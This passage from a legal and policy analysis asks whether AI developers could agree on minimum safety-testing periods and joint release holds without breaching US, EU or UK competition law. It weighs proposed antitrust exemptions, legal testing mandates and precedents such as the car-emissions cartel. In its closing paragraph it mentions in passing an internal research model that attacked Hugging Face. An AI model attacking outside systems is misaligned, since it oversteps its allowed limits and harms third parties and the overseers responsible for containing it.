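The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which the Ohio Republican Bob Latta offered to the House's defence bill, goes further. It begins with the same wording as the 2015 act. It would protect good-faith exchanges of information or assistance about AI security risks, as well as exchanges "for the exclusive purpose of coordinating strategies" that reduce those risks through delay.

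Latta's second part comes closest of these proposals to protecting a non-undercutting agreement. But it protects companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" in order to coordinate a delay, and does not clearly protect the delay itself. A, B and C could argue that the protection would be pointless if they could plan a delay and then be sued for carrying it out. A plaintiff could answer that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and that Congress exempts agreements explicitly when it intends to. The plaintiff's reading is closer to the text, although a judge might well find the companies' reading more sensible.

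The word "exclusive" would also cause trouble. Suppose C is two months behind and welcomes a joint hold partly because it needs time to catch up. If an email shows this, the plaintiff can argue that C's purpose was not exclusively security, and C may lose its protection.

### Progress through Congress

The Schiff and Banks bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105* (2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914* (2026) lists a House bill with the same stated purpose, introduced on the same day and sent to the House Judiciary Committee. Neither bill had gone further when those pages were current.

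The annual defence bill was a quicker route, because Congress passes one every year and members attach unrelated proposals to it. Bloomberg reported in September, citing an unnamed person, that the Schiff and Banks proposal had been added to the bill for fiscal 2027. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) likewise reported that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the exemption was still in the bill by September.

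Congress was still negotiating the final bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As of early December, neither the exemption for sharing information nor Latta's broader version was known to have become law. If the exemption is dropped from the defence bill, Congress will have little time to pass it another way, because all unpassed bills lapse in early January, when the newly elected members take their seats. Schiff and Banks would then have to reintroduce their bill.

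### The case for an exemption

Supporters of an exemption have to show that coordination between rivals would make the public safer. Kanter, the former head of the Antitrust Division, doubts this. Mondaq quotes him as saying that AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products".

Any of the companies could test for eight weeks without asking its rivals, but it may lose customers by doing so, as Ash did in the earlier example. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage is the reason the companies might honor such an agreement. But a plaintiff could quote Amodei's sentence to a jury as evidence against them, because a cartel also protects its members' commercial advantage.

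Supporters of an exemption also need to show that antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. Felstead fears that it deters useful cooperation, while Kanter and OpenAI's Chris Lehane think developers can work together on safety without an exemption.

Kanter and Lehane are probably right about warnings and shared tests, but their view is much less convincing for a fixed waiting period or a joint hold. So the exemption with the most support in Congress would protect conduct that is mostly lawful already. Few people defend fixed waiting periods or joint holds, which do need an exemption.

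Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, made a different objection. She said existing laws can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products", and that "there's no AI exemption" from them. This argument, like the earlier one that liability is enough, is a better answer for ordinary faults than for a rare disaster.

An exemption should also achieve something that milder measures cannot. Under a proposal published in Lawfare, the two agencies would announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. An announcement would be quicker than legislation, but like any guidance, it would not stop consumers from suing.

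Supporters of the exemption would find it hardest to show that the largest companies would not abuse it. Ferguson called the combination of regulation and an exemption "moat-digging" and said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of it. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. An exemption could also let the established companies stop competing with one another.

A newcomer might worry about the cost of required tests. If they cost $20 million for each model, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on testing one model, while a newcomer with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent. If the large companies also choose the tests, they can add expensive ones that they pass easily. Aidan Gomez of Cohere said the rules cannot come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

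Supporters can reply that an exemption need not add burdens for newcomers. Congress could limit it to models above a high capability threshold, require outside experts to choose the tests, and let any developer join on equal terms. It could also require the companies to publish their agreement and invite the Justice Department to their meetings. These conditions address Gomez's objection fairly well, but they do less to preserve competition among the members, because an agreement to wait limits that competition even when it is made openly.

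Ferguson's objection only partly applies to OpenAI. The company supports federal regulation but says it doesn't need a waiver to discuss safety, so it is not publicly asking for both.

An exemption with conditions can lead to lawsuits over whether they were met. In 1994 Congress let American universities agree on how to calculate financial aid, provided that they admitted students without considering whether they could pay. In 2022 former students sued a group of leading universities, alleging that some had favoured the children of wealthy donors and so had never qualified for the exemption. Ten of the universities settled for a total of $284 million. An AI exemption limited to "good faith" or an "exclusive" purpose would expose developers to the same kind of lawsuit. A, B and C would have a defence, but they might spend years proving that they had met its conditions.

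Exemptions can also remain in force after the reasons for them are gone. Congress gave insurers a partial exemption in 1945 and did not narrow it for health insurers until 2021. An expiry date would help, though the 2015 act shows that it can leave companies unprotected if Congress is slow to renew the exemption. A reasonable compromise would be an exemption that expires after five years but still protects companies for anything they did before then.

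### What the Chamber's experts thought

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce published its survey of antitrust experts on 17 November 2026. The Chamber asked them about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Respondents could say that existing law was enough and no exemption was needed, or that "an exemption or guidance" was needed because such agreements are legally risky whatever their motive.

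Most respondents wanted guidance but no exemption. One favoured a business review letter and added, "I only wish I had more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better." Another thought any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance, to avoid a "slippery slope".

One expert instead opposed any exemption, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they lack the incentive to protect the public. The expert thought the best policy would be regulation that applies before a product causes harm. Under such regulation, developers would not need a non-undercutting agreement, because the law would serve the same purpose.

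The survey is only modest evidence. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and does not name them. It describes the result in words such as "most" and "virtually no one", so the size of the majority is unclear. The second option also combined an exemption with guidance, which is a very different remedy, and several respondents had to explain that they wanted only one of the two. Antitrust lawyers may be the group least inclined to favour exemptions from antitrust law, but they also know best how companies have used past exemptions, and their dislike of this one seems to have crossed political lines.

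### Why a legal requirement is not a conspiracy

If Congress ordered every frontier developer to test for eight weeks, A, B and C would all wait, but none of them would have agreed to anything, so Section 1 would not apply.

The leading case is *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), which concerned rent control. Voters in Berkeley, California, had limited rents in 1980, and some landlords sued, arguing that the limits amounted to price fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the city had imposed the limits and the landlords merely obeyed them. It added that if the landlords had agreed among themselves to hold rents down, concern for their tenants would not have been a defense.

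A, B and C are in much the same position as those landlords. Agreeing among themselves to wait eight weeks is legally risky even if it makes everyone safer, but the same wait is lawful if the government requires it. A federal requirement would be even less open to an antitrust challenge than Berkeley's, because Congress wrote the Sherman Act and can depart from it in a later law.

The law has to set the requirement itself, though. California once required wine producers to file price schedules, which every wholesaler then had to follow. The state neither chose the prices nor checked whether they were reasonable. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the scheme violated the Sherman Act, because private companies were fixing prices with the state's help. A state would have the same problem if it ordered AI developers to follow whatever testing period the three largest of them chose. The law would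 be much easier to defend if state officials set the period or closely supervised the choice.

This could matter soon, because Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

A legal requirement also protects developers only for the testing it requires. If the law required eight weeks and A, B and C privately agreed on ten, the law would treat the extra two weeks like any other agreement between competitors.

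### Asking for a law together

Rivals may generally work together to ask for a law, even one that would hurt other companies. In the 1950s a group of railroads hired a publicity firm to turn the public and state governments against long-distance trucks. The truckers sued, and in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid a joint effort to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even if the companies want to damage their competitors. The Court reasoned that a democratic government needs to know what people want and that people have a right to tell it.

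So A, B and C could together write a bill requiring eight weeks of testing, hire lobbyists and present it to Congress, even if the bill might cause D to lose customers.

A, B and C may ask Congress for a waiting period, but by the reasoning of *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), they may not agree to withhold their next models until Congress passes one. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to pay, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within two weeks, but the Supreme Court held that the boycott was unlawful. Unlike the railroads, which had wanted a law that would restrain trade, the lawyers restrained trade to get the law they wanted.

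The *Noerr* rule protects requests to the government, not to private bodies. That is why the steel companies in *Allied Tube* lost, even though many governments adopted the private code they had tried to influence. If A and B jointly pressed the proposed AI standards body for a test that C's models would fail, they could not count on the rule. It also doesn't protect a sham, such as a company filing a series of baseless complaints with a regulator only to delay D.

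Within these limits, developers that sincerely want more testing can campaign for it together at much less legal risk than by signing the example agreement.

### The proposed 60 to 90 day wait

Amodei seems to have come to prefer legislation. He had already written in September that regulation covering every US frontier company was "the most effective method of pacing", as quoted in The American Conservative. In his second essay, on 30 November, he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a rule linking the growth of capabilities to progress on safety.

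Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The limit doesn't set a minimum testing period before release, so on its own it would let A start selling a model on the first day, as long as A's researchers didn't use the model to build its successor.

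As with Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version, the amount of work lost would depend on how much the new model would speed up research. A company that waits 90 days loses about nine days of work if the model would make research 10 per cent faster, and 90 days if it would double the speed. The rule would therefore slow companies most when AI was doing most to improve itself, which is presumably what Amodei wants.

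A release minimum would have to come from the outline's compulsory tests and the power to block a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This resembles a required test result more than a required number of weeks. Developers would not gain by skipping the tests, and those that ran them quickly and well would not have to spend weeks idle.

Anthropic had earlier circulated a draft bill that gave the government a weaker power. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* criticises the draft for overriding state laws without offering a strong enough federal standard in return. If a developer may sell its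 model while the court decides, it can still gain a few weeks on competitors by hurrying, which it could not do if it had to wait for approval.

### The federal bills

The leading bills did not yet set a minimum for testing. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the draft would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents. Companies that failed to comply could pay up to $1 million a day. The draft would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

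Under these duties, A would learn more about how B tests its models, which helps in an assurance game. But an audit every six months may come after B has released two or three models, and a company can publish a framework that contains little.

The penalty would also be too small to prevent undercutting. In the earlier example, A gained $200 million by releasing five weeks early. If Congress applied the same daily penalty to an early release, A would pay $35 million for those 35 days and keep $165 million.

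By November, Trahan was reworking a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might go ahead without its co-author, Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, the new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Amodei's proposed wait addresses the same danger, but Trahan's reported changes would make companies disclose such work without making them delay it.

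Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would require developers to adopt safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing. OpenAI said it supported the Obernolte and Trahan framework and was open to the Senate proposal. Federal involvement in testing could develop into a real minimum standard, but only if the government can keep a model from being released when it does badly on the tests.

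The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for stricter rules. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the two thirds needed in each to override a veto, and President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. Any new law will therefore need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

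### Objections to a requirement

In 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). Regulatory capture means companies gaining control of the rules meant to restrain them. The charge applies to any law that a leading company asks for, though Sacks was not talking about the 2026 bills. The American Conservative similarly argues that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle".

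The charge justifies examining the details of each requirement, but not rejecting them all. A rule that covers only the most capable models doesn't apply to most newcomers until they build one. It also binds Anthropic, and officials write it in public, so rivals can object before it takes effect. A private agreement among A, B and C would give D none of these protections unless its members chose to add them. However, a developer of freely downloadable models might reach the threshold with far less revenue than Anthropic has, and the cost would then fall on it much as Gomez fears.

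Sacks has also argued that liability already makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In a passage that Zvi quotes and agrees with, Amodei writes that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. This would partly prevent the legal minimum from becoming a maximum, because A could still be liable for stopping at eight weeks if a careful developer would have continued. Amodei also wants states to be able to set stricter rules than federal law does.

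A legal requirement has other weaknesses. It needs a testing office with enough staff. American law can reach foreign developers that sell in the United States, but it cannot stop them from releasing a model elsewhere. The requirement may also take years to pass and longer to revise, while the list of dangerous capabilities changes every few months. A, B and C could sign their agreement next month and change its test list the month after. That speed is the best argument for an exemption, at least until a good law exists.

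### The example agreement under each approach

The table is based on the assumptions that the broad exemption covers agreements on testing and release, and that the legal requirement specifies both a minimum set of tests and a testing period.

| Clause | Information-sharing exemption | Broad exemption | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Eight weeks of testing | Not protected | Protected | The law sets the period, so no promise is needed |
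| 2. Evaluator's confirmation | Protects the evaluator's warnings at most | Protected | A public or licensed tester confirms the tests |
| 3. Joint hold | Protects the notice of a failed test, but probably not the hold | Protected | Works only if officials can order comparable models held |
| 4. Results through the evaluator | Mostly protected | Protected | Results go to the regulator |
| 5. Penalty for early release | Not protected | Protected | The government imposes fines |

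An exemption for sharing information would barely reduce what A, B and C could owe. It would protect the messages between them, but the subscribers in the earlier example would be suing over the delay. Unless Congress ruled it out, a plaintiff might use a protected message as evidence of the unprotected agreement. Latta's version could change the result for clause 3 if a court read it generously. It would do less for clause 1, because once a model has passed every test in week three, it poses no identified risk that the remaining five weeks could reduce.

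A broad exemption would solve the legal problem and let B and C hold A to the agreement. Courts generally refuse to enforce a promise that breaks the antitrust laws, so if A released early under present law, it could try to escape the penalty by arguing that the agreement was illegal. Even with an exemption, D would remain free to undercut all three, and the public would depend on the companies to choose a demanding minimum. Congress could reduce the risk of a weak minimum by protecting only agreements whose tests a public body had approved, but that would involve much of the same work as writing a legal testing requirement.

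A legal testing requirement would also bind D, which no exemption can do. Clause 3 would be the hardest part of the agreement to replace. If A's model failed a federal test for breaking into computer networks, B and C could still sell their models as soon as they had completed the ordinary list of tests, unless the law let officials demand the same test from them. Amodei says that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, and a law without this power would create the same danger after every failed test.

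The approaches can also work together. Even under a legal minimum, A would want to warn B about a flaw on the day A discovered it, before any regulator had updated the tests. The Schiff and Banks proposal would protect that warning, and B could act on it without an agreement with A.

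## How European Union and United Kingdom law would treat the agreement

A, B and C sell their models worldwide, so permission from the US government would not be enough. In the 1980s the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, penalised foreign wood pulp producers for coordinating the prices they charged European customers. The American producers argued that a US statute exempted their export association from antitrust law. In 1988 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected that defence. European law applied because the producers had carried out their arrangement by selling in Europe, and the US statute allowed them to form an export cartel but did not require it.

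An American exemption for the example agreement would fail in Europe for the same reason. An American law requiring the tests would work better, because companies that each obey a law are not making an agreement with one another. The developers could also leave Europe out of their agreement, but A could then launch there after three weeks of testing, and someone in Paris could use the model to attack a target anywhere.

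### What Article 101 forbids

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition (Czapracka, Harjula and colleagues, 2023, *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules*). The treaty's examples include agreements that limit production or technical development. The ban also covers looser coordination, so A, B and C would gain little by leaving their promises unwritten.

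Some agreements, such as price fixing, are so clearly harmful that an enforcer only has to show what the companies agreed. Lawyers call these restrictions by object, and the law firm Slaughter and May explains that enforcers need not prove they had any effect on the market. For other agreements, the enforcer must compare the market with how it would probably have looked without the agreement.

An agreement can restrict competition by object even if the parties had good intentions. Irish beef processors had agreed to pay some of their group to leave an industry that had too many slaughterhouses, and said they were rescuing it from a crisis. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that this aim was irrelevant to whether the agreement's object was to restrict competition.

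EU law is still somewhat more open than American law to aims other than competition. In 2002 the Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid lawyers to form partnerships with accountants, because the rule protected lawyers' independence. But in 2023 it ruled that this reasoning cannot justify a restriction by object. The reasoning may also not extend to A, B and C, because they sell products rather than regulate a profession.

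Their better hope is the exception in the article's third paragraph, which in principle is open even to restrictions by object, whereas the American per se rule allows no justification. A, B and C would have to prove four things:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to that benefit.
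4. The companies cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

If the companies failed any one of the four conditions, the agreement would be void and A could ignore the penalty in clause 5. The Commission could also fine each company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

### The car emissions decision

In July 2021 the Commission fined German car makers over an agreement that covered only technology. The case concerned AdBlue, a liquid that diesel cars inject into their exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more of it can run cleaner in some driving conditions but needs a bigger AdBlue tank or more frequent refills.

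The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish text of its official summary, traces the agreement to a meeting on 25 June 2009. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed there to fit small tanks in Europe for AdBlue, a fluid used to clean diesel exhaust. Small tanks save weight and space. These would last 10,000 kilometres between refills, which for most manufacturers meant a capacity of eight to ten litres. The companies also signalled to one another that none would try to clean exhaust better than the law required, and they exchanged data on tank sizes and AdBlue consumption.

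The companies never carried out the plan. Their actual tanks stayed much larger than the ones they had discussed, and on 1 October 2014 they accepted that they would not agree on a uniform size. This was no defence, because, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* points out, an agreement can be an infringement by object whether or not the companies implement it.

The case did not depend on any breach of emission standards either. Those standards set a minimum, and the Commission expected the manufacturers to compete above it. According to EUbusiness, the manufacturers had removed the uncertainty about whether any of them would go further than the law required. They claimed that such technical matters had nothing to do with competition. According to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, the Commission answered that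 they advertised their cars' environmental performance and that in internal documents they treated refills as something customers cared about.

The fines came to about €875 million, of which Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million, according to Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, so it reduced every fine by 20 per cent.

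To calculate the fines, the European Commission took 16 per cent of each company's yearly sales of the affected cars, multiplied that by the 5.27 years the conduct lasted, and added another 16 per cent of yearly sales as a deterrent. If A sold covered models worth €5 billion a year in Europe and kept the example agreement for one year, the same method would give a starting figure of €1.6 billion. If A's worldwide turnover were €20 billion, the fine could not exceed €2 billion.

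The conduct resembles the alleged delay of pollution controls in the American smog case, except that here the companies admitted their part. The closest equivalent in AI would be a promise by A, B and C to test no more than the law requires. They would risk liability even if A broke the promise and went on testing for twelve weeks.

Developers should also avoid agreeing not to publicize extra testing. In April 2025 the Commission fined car makers and their trade association about €458 million, and the British authority imposed fines of about £78 million, partly because the companies had agreed not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required. Clause 4 would resemble that agreement if it stopped A from publishing its own test results.

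### Cooperation the Commission left alone

On the day of the 2021 decision, the Commission's competition department wrote to the car makers about the rest of their joint work. The letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021) lists the kinds of cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further. Several of them have counterparts in the example agreement.

The manufacturers had jointly written minimum quality requirements for some parts. The department accepted this because each manufacturer could set stricter requirements and the joint ones did not seem to limit how well the systems worked. It also accepted a shared software platform for dosing AdBlue because each company used its own data for each model. A, B and C could defend a common set of danger tests in the same way if each may add its own.

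The department also accepted talks about the supply of AdBlue, provided the companies pooled their demand forecasts anonymously. Anonymity is harder to preserve with only three developers. If the evaluator announces that an unnamed member has failed a danger test, B knows it was A or C. The department also allowed the companies to prepare a common position on future laws, as long as they did not use those discussions to coordinate what they sold.

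The letter therefore supports the words "at least" in clause 1 but not the wait, because a common minimum for a car part does not stop a manufacturer from selling a finished car.

### Standards and sustainability agreements

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) explain how it assesses such cooperation. Under them, an ordinary technical standard normally raises no problem if anyone may help to write it, the procedure is transparent, outsiders get access to it on fair terms and nobody has to comply. A, B and C must comply with their agreement, so they could not rely on that rule.

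A chapter on sustainability fits these agreements better. The Commission accepts that cooperation between rivals can address market failures that regulation does not fully cure (Kloub, Carroll and Dainesi Signoret, *Sustainability Agreements in the EU*, 2023), and supporters of non-undercutting agreements make much the same argument. The Commission also defines sustainability broadly, to include aims such as human rights and resilient infrastructure (Conventus Law). Testing whether a model can shut down a power grid might qualify under infrastructure, but a general aim of making AI safer would be hard to fit.

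Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines* describes a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards, with six conditions. An agreement that meets all six avoids a finding of harmful effects, but the safe harbour does not protect an agreement that restricts competition by object. The table rests on the assumption that the Commission would treat AI safety as sustainability.

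| Condition | Example agreement |
|---|---|
| Any interested competitor can help develop the standard, through a transparent process | Met only if D can take part |
| Companies outside it have no duty to comply | Met |
| Members may apply higher standards | Met, since eight weeks is a minimum |
| Members exchange only the sensitive information the standard needs | Mostly met by clause 4 |
| Outsiders can use the standard on fair terms | Met if the evaluator also serves D |
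| Prices do not rise much and quality does not fall much, or the members hold at most 20 per cent of the market | Doubtful |

The members hold far more than 20 per cent of the market, so to meet the last condition they would have to show that customers who wait five extra weeks for a better model suffer no significant loss of quality.

The Commission's most helpful precedent is *CECED* (1999), in which it approved an agreement among makers of over 90 per cent of Europe's washing machines to stop producing and importing the least efficient ones. The makers could sell inefficient machines more cheaply, so each had a reason not to stop alone. Buyers recovered the higher purchase price through lower electricity bills, and the Commission put the benefit to society at more than seven times the extra cost.

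A promise never to sell a model that has failed a danger test would closely resemble the washing-machine makers' agreement. Clause 1 differs more because it delays good models along with bad ones. The washing-machine makers also had measurements of each machine's electricity use, whereas developers cannot yet measure how much a test reduces the chance of a disaster.

### The four conditions applied to the example agreement

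Clause 1 could meet the first condition if the tests find serious faults, because a safer model is a better product. But it could do so only for the weeks that someone actually spends looking for faults.

The second condition is harder to meet, because under the 2023 guidelines benefits to society count only to the extent that the customers who bear the cost share in them. In the earlier example, 50 million subscribers lost $600 million, and cutting the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in a thousand was worth $1 billion. If the disaster would hurt all eight billion people equally, the subscribers' share of that benefit is only about $6 million. To cover their loss, the agreement would have to cut the chance of disaster by nearly one in ten. A, B and C would do better to prove benefits that their customers receive directly, such as fewer leaks of private files.

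Clause 1 would probably fail the third condition, because the companies could achieve the same safety by allowing release as soon as the tests are complete. The companies have a better chance of meeting the fourth condition. An agreement can cover an entire industry if its members still compete strongly on something important, and A, B and C would still compete on price and what their models can do.

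Clause 3 would fail the third condition as written, because the hold has no time limit, but could meet it with the ten-day retest. The Commission might still call the hold a restriction by object, because rivals would be agreeing to withhold products. But the Commission has little experience with joint safety testing, and such testing plausibly helps customers, so a court might require evidence of harmful effects.

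### Britain's more generous rule for climate change

UK competition law is very similar to the EU's. The Competition Act 1998 contains the same prohibition and the same four conditions. Since January 2025, the Act has also applied to agreements made abroad that are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade in the UK.

The UK differs from the EU mainly in the guidance on green agreements that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published in October 2023. For most environmental agreements, the CMA compares customers' losses with their benefits, as the European Commission does, but for agreements that fight climate change it counts the benefits to everyone in the UK.

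This would matter a great deal if the CMA extended it to AI. Suppose two million of the 50 million subscribers live in the UK, so the delay costs them $24 million. Those subscribers' share of the $1 billion benefit is about $250,000, but the share of all 69 million UK residents is about $8.6 million. If the CMA counted the benefit to all residents, the agreement would pass by cutting the chance of disaster by about three in a thousand.

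There is a good argument for treating AI safety agreements like climate agreements, because carbon emissions and a virus designed with AI both harm people who bought nothing from the company responsible, and no country can protect itself from either alone. But companies can count the tonnes of carbon that an agreement saves, and UK law sets national targets to count them against. Neither is true of catastrophic AI risk. The CMA's guidance also covers only the environment, whereas the EU defines sustainability broadly, so A, B and C cannot rely on the CMA's guidance as written.

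British ministers have a stronger power to exclude an agreement from the prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They used it in March 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. Such an order would protect A, B and C from private claims under the prohibition as well as from the CMA. As with Section 708 in the United States, though, the three developers would need a government willing to act.

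### Asking for guidance first

Companies could once get the Commission's approval for a particular agreement, through a formal exemption decision or an informal comfort letter. ICC's *Comments on the revised EC Horizontal BERs and HGL* (2023) notes that this changed with Regulation 1/2003, which has applied since May 2004. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the four conditions.

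The Commission can still send a guidance letter on a new or unresolved question, and the example agreement raises new questions. According to Conventus Law, the Commission has an open-door policy for sustainability agreements. In July 2025, it gave a port operator a favourable letter about a plan for terminals to buy electric equipment jointly. But the Commission chooses which requests to answer, and its letters, like American business review letters, do not bind courts.

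The CMA offers more certainty on green agreements. If companies disclose everything and the CMA raises no concerns, it promises not to fine them later for following the plan they discussed. In 2023 it gave the Fairtrade Foundation guidance on these terms about a plan for supermarkets to commit to buying more Fairtrade goods. Customers can still sue, but in both the EU and the UK they generally recover only their actual loss, so the $600 million in the example would not triple to $1.8 billion.

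A, B and C would need consistent answers from both authorities and from the US authorities. If the Commission insisted that developers be free to release a model as soon as its tests were complete, while the Justice Department had cleared a fixed period, the developers would in practice have to drop the fixed period everywhere, because once one of them had released a model in Europe, the others would have no reason to hold theirs back elsewhere.

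### What European officials have said about AI

Within days of Amodei's September essay, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing frontier models, as Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported on 16 September. The next day, Perlman's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (2026) reported that Europe's top antitrust enforcer saw competition as a way to reduce AI risk, but also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. Both officials could support stricter law, but the antitrust chief's view is a bad sign for a private agreement. In March, the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, had said that her officials were examining the whole AI supply chain and warned that companies could entrench their power, according to Investor.bg's *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата“ AI дейност на Big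 Tech*.

The EU already has some of the law that Amodei wants. Much of it took effect in August 2025, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A, B and C need no agreement to do what the Act requires, but the Act sets no eight-week minimum and does not make one company hold back its model when another's fails.

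In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, the competition lawyer Stijn Huijts also argues that the Act generally leaves out internal research models and pre-market testing, so it might not have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face. He thinks rivals may be able to discuss common safety standards if they structure the talks carefully and do not make it harder for newcomers to enter the market or grow. That would allow A, B and C to write shared danger tests, and perhaps shared rules for containing models during testing, but it would help them little with a promise to wait.
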